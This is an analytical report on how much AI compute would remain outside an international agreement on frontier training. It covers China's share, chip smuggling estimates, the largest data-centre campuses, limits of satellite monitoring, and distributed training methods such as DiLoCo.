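An agreement between the two AI superpowers would still leave more than three million H100e uncovered. Those chips are spread over many countries, so the 22 runs are an upper limit that nobody would come near. But many more countries would have to sign before the total was low enough to rule out a frontier run.

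Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 14 percent, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's ownership estimate puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. It covers chips that the five designers are on record as selling to companies based in China, and leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers, and anything Chinese companies rent abroad.

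| What the estimate counts | China's share at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales to Chinese companies | just over 5 percent | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Chips in China, including smuggled ones | about 9 percent | 1.8 to 1.9 million |
| Chips in China plus those rented abroad | about 14 percent | 2.8 million |

The second and third rows come from ChinaTalk's separate tallies of legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to its ownership figure gives nearly the same result as the second row, and both are close to the 10 percent in the customs-based estimate. So the estimates for China agree more closely than their range of 5 to 14 percent suggests. For an agreement whose duties depend on where chips are, 9 or 10 percent is the figure to use, because 5 percent would understate the size of a Chinese holdout by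 half.

If the duties depended on ownership instead, the US share would change too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in other countries, and some of the chips in the US belong to other companies. An agreement that applied to any chip in the US or owned by an American company would therefore cover more than 72 percent, even if the US were its only member.

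### Chips missing from the records

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Smuggling is one large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock.

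Epoch AI reached that number by estimating the same flow at both ends. At the exporting end, it added up allegations from US indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about 250,000 of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

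At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might handle. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added a margin for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and arrived at a median estimate of 700,000.

The two medians are fairly close, which is reassuring. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, but that is justified only if their errors are independent, and both rely partly on the same press reports and court cases. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not an independent check either, because it and Epoch AI's seller-based method both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A single new case can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the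 Supermicro case became public.

Customs records sometimes reveal hidden chips, because the exporting and importing countries each keep their own. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but members of an agreement could check a holdout's trade in the same way, using its trading partners' records.

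This method doesn't work for chips that a country makes itself. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips differ by a factor of four. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000, and the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. You et al. suspect that the Commerce figure covers only chips made entirely within China. They settled on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e. The Commerce figure would equal only about 150,000 H100e even if all 200,000 chips were the faster 910C model.

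A total can also jump quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100e. If the shipment went through, the mainland's total would rise by about a third from its end-2025 level.

Errors of this size make the percentage useless for an agreement that aims at 99 percent coverage. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than six times the 200,000 H100e that make up 1 percent of the stock. Megaspeed's missing chips alone are equivalent to about 110,000 H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips and equates them to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. If China joined the agreement, the rules would apply to those chips, but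 companies that bought them on the black market would have good reason not to declare them.

### One percent of the stock is enough for a frontier run

One percent of the end-2025 stock is 200,000 H100e, the size of the largest single site in the world in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If those chips worked as one cluster for 90 days, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40 percent utilisation, they would deliver:

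200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 1.2e27 FLOP

A coalition that covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute can still leave enough for a frontier training run. The remaining 1 percent can supply slightly more than the 1e27 FLOP estimated for the largest runs of 2026, and more than twice the compute behind Grok 4.

The result holds fairly well under less favourable assumptions. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would be about 6e26 FLOP, still more than Grok 4 used. If utilisation is also only 20 percent, it falls to 3e26 FLOP, about 15 times what GPT-4 used. If half of a 1e27 FLOP run were reinforcement learning, at the low utilisation assumed earlier, the run would take six months. The same chips could also support a whole development programme at MiniMax's ratio of total compute to final-run compute, which would require about 180,000 H100e for a year.

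An agreement would have needed 99.2 percent coverage to leave fewer than 160,000 H100e uncovered at the end of 2025, and it will need 99.7 percent at the end of 2026. It will need more than 99.9 percent to leave fewer than 43,000 uncovered, the level below which the total alone rules out a run of 1e27 FLOP.

### A fixed percentage of a growing stock

Those thresholds move because the world stock is growing fast. One percent of it was 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and will be about 500,000 a year later. An agreement that required 99 percent of compute to be covered would let the uncovered amount grow 2.5-fold a year.

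The table assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which is far from certain, and uses the same growth rates for training compute as before. The last three rows show the share of the world stock that a 90-day run would need.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100e | 50 million | 125 million | 310 million |
| One percent of it | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 3.1 million |
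| Largest run, growing 5 times a year | 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Largest run, growing 3 times a year | 0.3 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Today's capability, falling 3 times a year | 0.3 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.006 percent |

A fixed percentage of the stock is a tolerable target for members who only want to know about the biggest projects, because the largest runs grow at least as fast as the stock in both projections. If those runs grow fivefold a year, 1 percent of the stock will no longer be enough for one of them by the end of 2028. But the same target will be nearly worthless by then for members who want to keep today's level of capability out of unmonitored hands, because 1 percent would be enough for about 175 runs that reach that level at once. Those members would do better to set a limit in H100e and lower it every year.

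The percentage covered can also rise while the holdouts' compute stays the same. Suppose chip-exporting members stopped all sales to holdouts that had 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Coverage would rise from 99 percent to 99.6 percent in a year and 99.8 percent in two because everyone else kept buying, but the holdouts would still have 200,000 H100e.

### What the sum assumes about the chips

The calculation for 1 percent treats 200,000 H100e as a single machine, but the total would be the same if the chips were spread across 200 sites of 1,000 each, in a dozen countries that don't trust one another. Their arrangement matters less if one government controls the chips and can order their owners to combine them. One percent of the world's chips, held by a state determined to train a frontier model, is therefore a bigger gap than 3 percent scattered among owners who aren't trying to. *Can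 the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, and discusses as a serious objection that China might pool what it has while the US could not.

The total also includes chips that already have other work, such as serving a cloud company's customers. Chip type matters too, because a million slow chips that add up to 200,000 H100e are much harder to use for one run than 80,000 fast ones. A total in H100e can also understate growth in the capacity to run models. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips have better memory and links. A holdout could therefore run many more agents without increasing its uncovered capacity, by replacing old chips with new ones of the same total H100e.

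## The largest uncovered campus as the measure

The second way to measure the gap is to count only the chips on the holdouts' largest campus. A developer can train with ordinary methods if all its chips are in one place, but if they are scattered over many sites, it has to change its methods or settle for a smaller run.

### How chips share a training run

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and calculate how to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions. They then apply these adjustments, which are called gradients. A large run can take a million steps, and each one normally has to finish before the next begins.

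A large model does not fit on one chip. During training, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, because the chips must store its value, its gradient and some running averages. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes, the memory of some 80 H100s, not counting working space. Developers therefore split the work across chips, usually in several ways at once.

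When training is split by data, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before it. In a split by layer, one group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next and later receives gradients back. The groups send little data, but they sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

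When a single layer is split across several chips, each chip does some of the multiplications and gets part of the result. The chips have to combine these parts before any of them can continue, and they do this several times per layer in every training step.

Meta used all of these splits when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Eight chips shared each layer, 16 of these groups formed an assembly line that held one copy of the model, and 128 copies worked in parallel. A step took about six seconds. The table gives rough estimates of how much data each chip had to send per step, calculated from the model and batch sizes in 16-bit numbers. Each H100 can send about 450 gigabytes (GB) a second to the other seven in its server, and about 50 GB a second over the network between servers.

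| Split | What the chips send | Amount per chip per step | Time over server links | Time over the building network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a layer | Partial results | 240 GB | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| By data | Gradients | 13 GB | 0.03 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| By layer | Intermediate results | 1 GB | 0.002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Sending the within-layer traffic over the building network would nearly double the length of a step, so developers keep that split inside a server or, with newer Nvidia systems, inside a rack of 72 chips. The other traffic is light enough for the building network, and much of it can travel while the chips are still calculating. (Many recent models also send each token to a few specialised sub-networks on different chips, which adds more heavy traffic.)

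Long-distance fibre is much slower per chip. A pair of fibres might carry 20 terabits a second, which would give 16,384 chips about 0.15 GB a second each. If every chip sent its gradients over that link separately, the exchange would add nearly a minute and a half to a step that otherwise lasts six seconds. Distance also adds a delay of about 5 microseconds per kilometre, which matters when chips must wait for one another hundreds of times a step. Developers can send far less data by combining gradients at each site first, and some do train across separate sites, but a single campus avoids the problem altogether.

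### What counts as a campus

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or an operator. It sets no hard limit on the distance between buildings, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 km. The buildings do not have to be networked together.

The 10 km figure is a convention with little basis in physics. A signal crosses 10 km of fibre in about 50 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a six-second training step. Whether two buildings can work together on one training run depends on how much fibre runs between them, which satellite images don't show.

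Epoch AI's site figures can therefore overstate the largest possible run. Epoch AI cautions that a data centre might not serve as one training cluster even if a network joins all its servers. Rankings by site and by single cluster differed in 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called Colossus 1 in Memphis the largest fully operational single cluster that September, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres. By Epoch AI's estimates, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had slightly more computing power than Colossus 1.

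Epoch AI's figures can also understate the size of a campus. Epoch lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, though both are in Memphis and belong to the same company. Its entry for the Malaysian campus Nusajaya leaves out three older buildings on the same site.

An agreement could count only buildings with a working link between them, much as the US rule of November 2026 adds up data centres linked to work as a unified whole. That is closer to what matters for training, but members would struggle to check for links in a holdout. Counting everything one owner or operator has within about 10 km is cruder, but members can do it from satellite images and public records. It also allows for an operator connecting its buildings later, which should be much quicker than constructing them. The site figures below follow Epoch AI's definition, so they are best read as what a campus could do if its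 operator connected everything and used it all for one run.

### The largest sites and how fast they grow

The table shows the five largest sites in Epoch AI's late-November 2026 figures. Power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware (IT power). The last column shows how long a 1e27 FLOP run would take using the whole site, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation.

| Site | Power (megawatts) | H100e | Days for 1e27 FLOP |
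|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 10 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 18 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 14 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 19 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 19 |

Rankings by power and by compute differ. New Carlisle is second by power but third by compute because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do fewer operations per watt than the newest Nvidia chips. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts (MW), although Colossus 2 already led by compute.

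This matters for an agreement because power is much easier to estimate from outside than compute. Compute per megawatt varies modestly among the American sites, from about 800 to 1,200 H100e, and much more among the foreign campuses below.

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted that trend to only ten record-setting data points, all estimates. When it varied the data at random to reflect the likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

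The size of the largest campus rises in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that three sites with 2 million to 3.7 million H100e would then open within a few months of one another.

A holdout could host a frontier run on a campus much smaller than the largest. A 90-day run of 1e27 FLOP takes 160,000 H100 equivalents, about a ninth of Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's June data, more than 20 sites had that much or were due to have it by the end of November, and all of them except Nusajaya were in the United States. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow faster than the largest sites, and fewer campuses will be big enough for one.

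### Large campuses outside the United States

Five campuses in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and China show how concentrated computing capacity can be outside the United States. They are included as examples of size, which does not imply that their host countries would stay out of an agreement. The table again assumes 40 percent utilisation and shows how long a 1e27 FLOP run would take on each whole campus in each number format.

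| Campus | Status | H100e | Days in 8-bit | Days in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Listed as operating | 584,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Estimated for December 2026 | 253,000 | 57 | 115 |
| Stargate UAE, full size | Projected for January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 7 | 14 |
| Ulanqab, China | Operating | 123,000 | 120 | 240 |
| Ulanqab, expanded | Projected for September 2027 | 388,000 | 37 | 75 |
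| Horinger, China | Operating | 81,000 | 180 | 360 |
| Horinger, expanded | Projected for February 2028 | 141,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Zhangbei, China | Operating | 32,000 | 450 | 900 |

Nusajaya, near Johor Bahru, is the only one of the five that could clearly host a frontier run in under three months today, but about half of its capacity depends on an assumption about construction. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists the last four buildings as operating from October 2026 because they looked mostly complete in April, and it allows three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity. Without those buildings, the campus has 282,000 H100e and the run would take 51 days. At the end of 2024, the campus had only 34,000 H100e.

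Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the Abu Dhabi site as under construction in November 2026, with no working AI compute. The December date for its first two buildings comes from comparing them with a similar building in Ajman, which was more than a year late. The 2028 projection is less certain, because reported export agreements suggest that the site's backers can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At 2.5 H100e each, two years' allowance would be 500,000 H100e, a quarter of the projection. Faster chips would close some of that gap, but probably not all of it unless the allowance rises.

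For Ulanqab and Horinger, both in Inner Mongolia, the 16-bit column is more realistic. Epoch AI thinks both sites run mainly on Huawei's Ascend 910C, which, like the A100, does 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers. In 16-bit, Ulanqab would need eight months for 1e27 FLOP, just inside the practical limit of about nine months, and Horinger would need a year. Epoch AI expects a building due to open at Horinger in February 2028 to use the newer Ascend 950, which does support 8-bit floating point, so the expanded campus should do somewhat better than its 16-bit figure. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the operator says the Ulanqab site is designed for large language models and handles training-related requests.

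Horinger's figure has the best-documented uncertainty. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so a training run using the whole site in 8-bit arithmetic could take about 100 to 400 days. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects another building to start operating in December 2026 and bring the central estimate to 104,000 H100e.

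Zhangbei, an Alibaba campus in Hebei province, is too small for a frontier run if Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* is right that it uses H20s, which do arithmetic slowly. Epoch AI's data from a month earlier put the campus at about 130,000 H100e, four times the current estimate. The earlier figure probably assumed H100-class chips, because at 169 MW it implies about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, close to what an H100 server draws per chip. If the earlier figure were correct, a run would take about 110 days instead of 450. On the current estimates, Nusajaya has less than three times Zhangbei's power but 18 times its computing capacity, so ranking foreign campuses by power alone would be badly misleading.

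### Why one campus can matter more than a larger total

Suppose one holdout has a single campus of 200,000 H100e, and another has 600,000 H100e split equally among 60 unconnected sites. The second has three times the total capacity, but a developer using the whole campus at the first could finish a 1e27 FLOP run in 72 days. The same run would take four years at any one of the 60 sites, where a nine-month run would reach only 1.9e26 FLOP.

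The real figures have a similar pattern. China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times what Nusajaya has now. But Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data-centre hubs and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Ulanqab and another Huawei site at Wuhu. Ulanqab has about a fifth of Nusajaya's capacity. If China stayed out of the agreement, it would be a much larger gap than Malaysia by total compute, but an ordinary single-site run would be easiest at Malaysia's Nusajaya campus.

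AI compute is concentrated enough worldwide that the campus measure captures much of it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American sites in the first version of Epoch AI's database held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly a sixth of all the AI chips delivered by then. The database now includes about 100 sites, some still under construction, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Nusajaya alone has slightly more than 1 percent of the 50 million H100e expected worldwide by the end of 2026.

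The size of the largest uncovered campus is best used as a warning sign. If that campus has 160,000 H100e or more, a developer with access and money could do a frontier run there without any new techniques. The holdouts' combined compute sets an upper limit on any run there, but the size of their largest campus does not, because a developer might link it to others. It also doesn't guarantee that a run of that size is possible, because other customers may be using most of the chips.

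That threshold should fall each year for members who care about capability. If it fell threefold over the next year, it would be about 54,000 H100e, or 107,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, and Ulanqab would be large enough in either format without adding chips.

### Whether visibility solves the problem

One could object that a large campus is the least worrying place for compute to be. Nobody can hide it, it takes a long time to build, and members would have only one operator and one host government to negotiate with. Hundreds of small sites would be much harder to find and even harder to bargain over. On this view, members should prefer a holdout whose chips are all in one place.

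Analysts can recognise a modern AI data centre by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computers inside. It believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye excluded a zone of nearly identical buildings because they had far too few cooling towers for AI servers. They judged that other buildings were operating partly because coloured ghost images of the fans indicated that the blades were moving. At Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings suggested that some chillers were switched off.

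Members would also get some warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the land clearing is visible from space. The Chinese campuses have taken about one to two years per building. Members would then have time to approach a host government before the chips arrive, when exporting members have the most leverage because they can attach conditions to the sale.

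The warning is less reliable for smaller sites. At Nusajaya's roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the 43,000 H100e that would just suffice for a nine-month frontier run at 50 percent utilisation would need only about 35 MW. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find. Some larger sites are also hard to find, because standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious external cooling. Epoch's database also concentrates on the United States, and Epoch acknowledges that it may have missed a large facility elsewhere. A government with its own satellites and informants would presumably find more of these sites.

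The larger problem is that images show how much capacity exists, but not who uses it or for what. The clearest case is Nusajaya, one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. Analysts have satellite and drone pictures of it, but Epoch AI still lists the owner of its chips as unknown. Epoch AI also calls ByteDance's ownership and use of Ulanqab "speculative". It says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who the users are or what share each has, because the rental deals are often secret.

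The developer using a campus's compute may not be its owner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic signed up for all of that site's capacity in May 2026, though SpaceXAI owns the chips. The change need not have altered how the buildings looked from above. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the larger site but doesn't give their shares. These arrangements are public because American companies announced them or disclosed them to investors, but a holdout's provider might do neither.

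Satellite images also wouldn't show what the chips are doing. The chips in a hot, busy building could be training a frontier model, answering chatbot requests or running thousands of small jobs for different customers. A developer using the whole Nusajaya campus could finish a frontier run in 25 days. Epoch AI's most recent high-resolution satellite image of the campus dates from March 2026, so several such runs could have taken place since then. More frequent images would help members follow construction, but a training run can start without any construction.

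Visibility makes it easier for members to negotiate with a campus operator, and the useful concession to ask for is information about customers, which KYC rules would have provided. An operator could agree to screen its customers and report large jobs even if its host country never joined, perhaps in exchange for continued access to new chips. If the operator of the largest uncovered campus did this and members could check its reports, the next largest uncovered campus would become the main concern. Where campuses are few and large, a handful of such deals might bring more compute under screening than signatures from another dozen countries with few chips.

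## When several sites can do the work of one campus

A holdout whose largest campus is too small for a frontier run could still host one if a developer made several sites work together. In distributed training, chips at separate sites carry out a single run. How much those chips count for depends on multi-site efficiency, which is the useful training work that linked sites deliver, as a share of what the same chips would deliver on one campus. It has two parts:

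multi-site efficiency = relative working time × relative value of each operation

Linked sites do less useful work when chips have to wait for data from another site, and when a change in training method makes each operation improve the model less. At 80 percent efficiency, 200,000 H100e spread across several sites do the work of 160,000 on one campus.

The loss from splitting a training run across sites depends mostly on the links between them. A few large data centres with dedicated fibre can train in the ordinary way and lose only some time. Sites with ordinary internet connections need a different method, and they usually lose time and get less value from their compute.

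### Large data centres with dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) analysed a hypothetical training run of 5e28 FLOP, about 50 times the largest runs of 2026. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, or 9 million H100e. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect them.

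Each site would train on a different share of the data and exchange gradients with the others at the end of every step. This works only if the exchange takes little time compared with the computing, so Epoch AI estimated how long each would take.

Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. Larger batches stop helping beyond a certain size, which it put at about 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published research. At that batch size, the run would take 1.8 million steps, and each step could last just under five seconds if the run were to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second of each step, or 5 percent, for the exchange.

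A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. The gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits), which a link carrying 6 petabits a second could send in about 190 milliseconds. Even in the worst case, where computing and communication never overlap, the run would take 105 days instead of 100, a multi-site efficiency of about 95 percent.

A link of that size has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. The batch size is probably the least certain number in the calculation. If the largest useful batch were half the size, each step would take half as long, and the links would need about twice the capacity to keep the delay at 5 percent.

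Training smaller models requires sending much less data between sites. If the chips at each site combined their gradients before sending them, Llama 3.1 would require only about 6.5 terabits per step. Sending that would take a third of a second on the pair of fibres in the earlier example, or about 5 percent of a six-second step.

Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, the software is more complex, and builders need permits in many places. A future training method might also need more communication than the links can carry. A developer in a holdout may have less choice, because it has to use the sites that already exist.

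Large developers have trained models across sites for some time, though they reveal little about how. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the training data across nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly all on one campus in Ohio. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one company coordinating a training run across many sites.

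Microsoft has described a network of AI data centres in different regions that would train models together. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the company had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, the longest distance in any of these accounts.

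SemiAnalysis also described three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, about 15 miles (24 km) from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away. Google was building high-bandwidth fibre into its sites in the region. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, these would be separate campuses, but they may be able to train one model together. None of these accounts includes a measured multi-site efficiency, so the 95 percent figure remains a calculation.

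### Sites with ordinary internet links

The ordinary method takes too long on slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that each exchange of gradients for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, would take eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, and that the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that needs far fewer exchanges. The name is short for distributed low-communication training, and the method works like this:

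1. Each site receives a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The difference shows how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model. The update includes momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the earlier updates.
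5. Each site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

In the main test, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction). Ordinary training with the same amount of compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often.

Going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1.

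DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still send the whole model at once, so they need a fast connection for a short time and sit idle while they wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange one at a time. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. They also shrink each number in the update to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the combined method needs a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

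### What happens as models grow

A method that works for tiny models could fail for large ones. To test this, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*) trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies of each model and exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher (or, in one case, lower) the final prediction error was than in ordinary training on the same amount of text.

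| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7 percent | +2.0 percent | +3.9 percent |
| 335 million parameters | +0.1 percent | +0.9 percent | +2.0 percent |
| 2.4 billion parameters | −0.1 percent | +0.3 percent | +1.1 percent |

The penalty rises with the number of copies and shrinks as models grow. From these results, Charles and colleagues predicted that two copies would beat ordinary training for models of several billion parameters, and the prediction held in training runs for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

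Part of that advantage comes from DiLoCo's momentum step, which a developer with one campus could also use. At 2.4 billion parameters, a single copy trained with that step had an error 0.4 percent lower than ordinary training. The fairer test of multi-site efficiency therefore compares eight copies with one copy under DiLoCo, and the error with eight is about 1.5 percent higher. Even small reductions in prediction error take a lot of computing. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

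In the earlier versions, all sites exchange updates on the same schedule, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a central coordinator that collects fragments from whichever sites are ready. The coordinator waits briefly for slower sites if there is time to spare, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the merged fragment back. A site that drops out can catch up later.

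Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on eight groups of chips scored about as well as models from ordinary training. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also mention that another team's variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training did.

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The run used 2 to 5 gigabits a second between regions, which existing connections between data centres can often supply. It was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links, but the technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. A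 more useful result is that the run was about as fast as one using the same method with all the chips in one data centre.

### The largest internet run and the frontier

Google's experiments used its own data centres. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run among volunteers who did not have to know or trust one another. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to:

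6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8e23 FLOP

Each participant contributed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and a blockchain system paid them for useful work. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but at most 20 counted towards any one update of the model, and the average was 16.9. Software scored participants' submissions by whether they improved the model, to keep out faulty or dishonest ones.

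The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were working 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet with a model only a seventh as large. The improvement came from heavier compression. Each site sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, at 2 bits each, and stored the rest to add to later updates. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller.

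Compressing updates too much makes the model less accurate. When Google's team cut updates to 4 bits, prediction error rose by 0.09 percent, but at 2 bits it rose by 32 percent. Covenant-72B used 2 bits successfully, probably because its sites stored what they left out of each update and sent it later.

The finished model beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, on two of seven tests and trailed it by up to about five points on the others. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. Because the data and training recipes also differed, the comparison can't measure multi-site efficiency, but it rules out a collapse in quality.

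Lidin and colleagues say Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind as of March 2026. It used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and a two-thousandth of the 1e27 FLOP estimated for the largest runs of 2026. The equivalent of a few hundred H100s typically contributed updates at any one time, whereas a 90-day frontier run needs 160,000.

However, Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, a 2,000-fold gap would close in about five and a half years.

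Training runs over the internet would reach a fixed level of capability much sooner. If the compute needed to match today's best models falls threefold a year and internet runs keep growing twentyfold a year, they would match those models in a little under two years, at about 1.3e26 FLOP. The growth in internet runs is the doubtful assumption, because it started from almost nothing.

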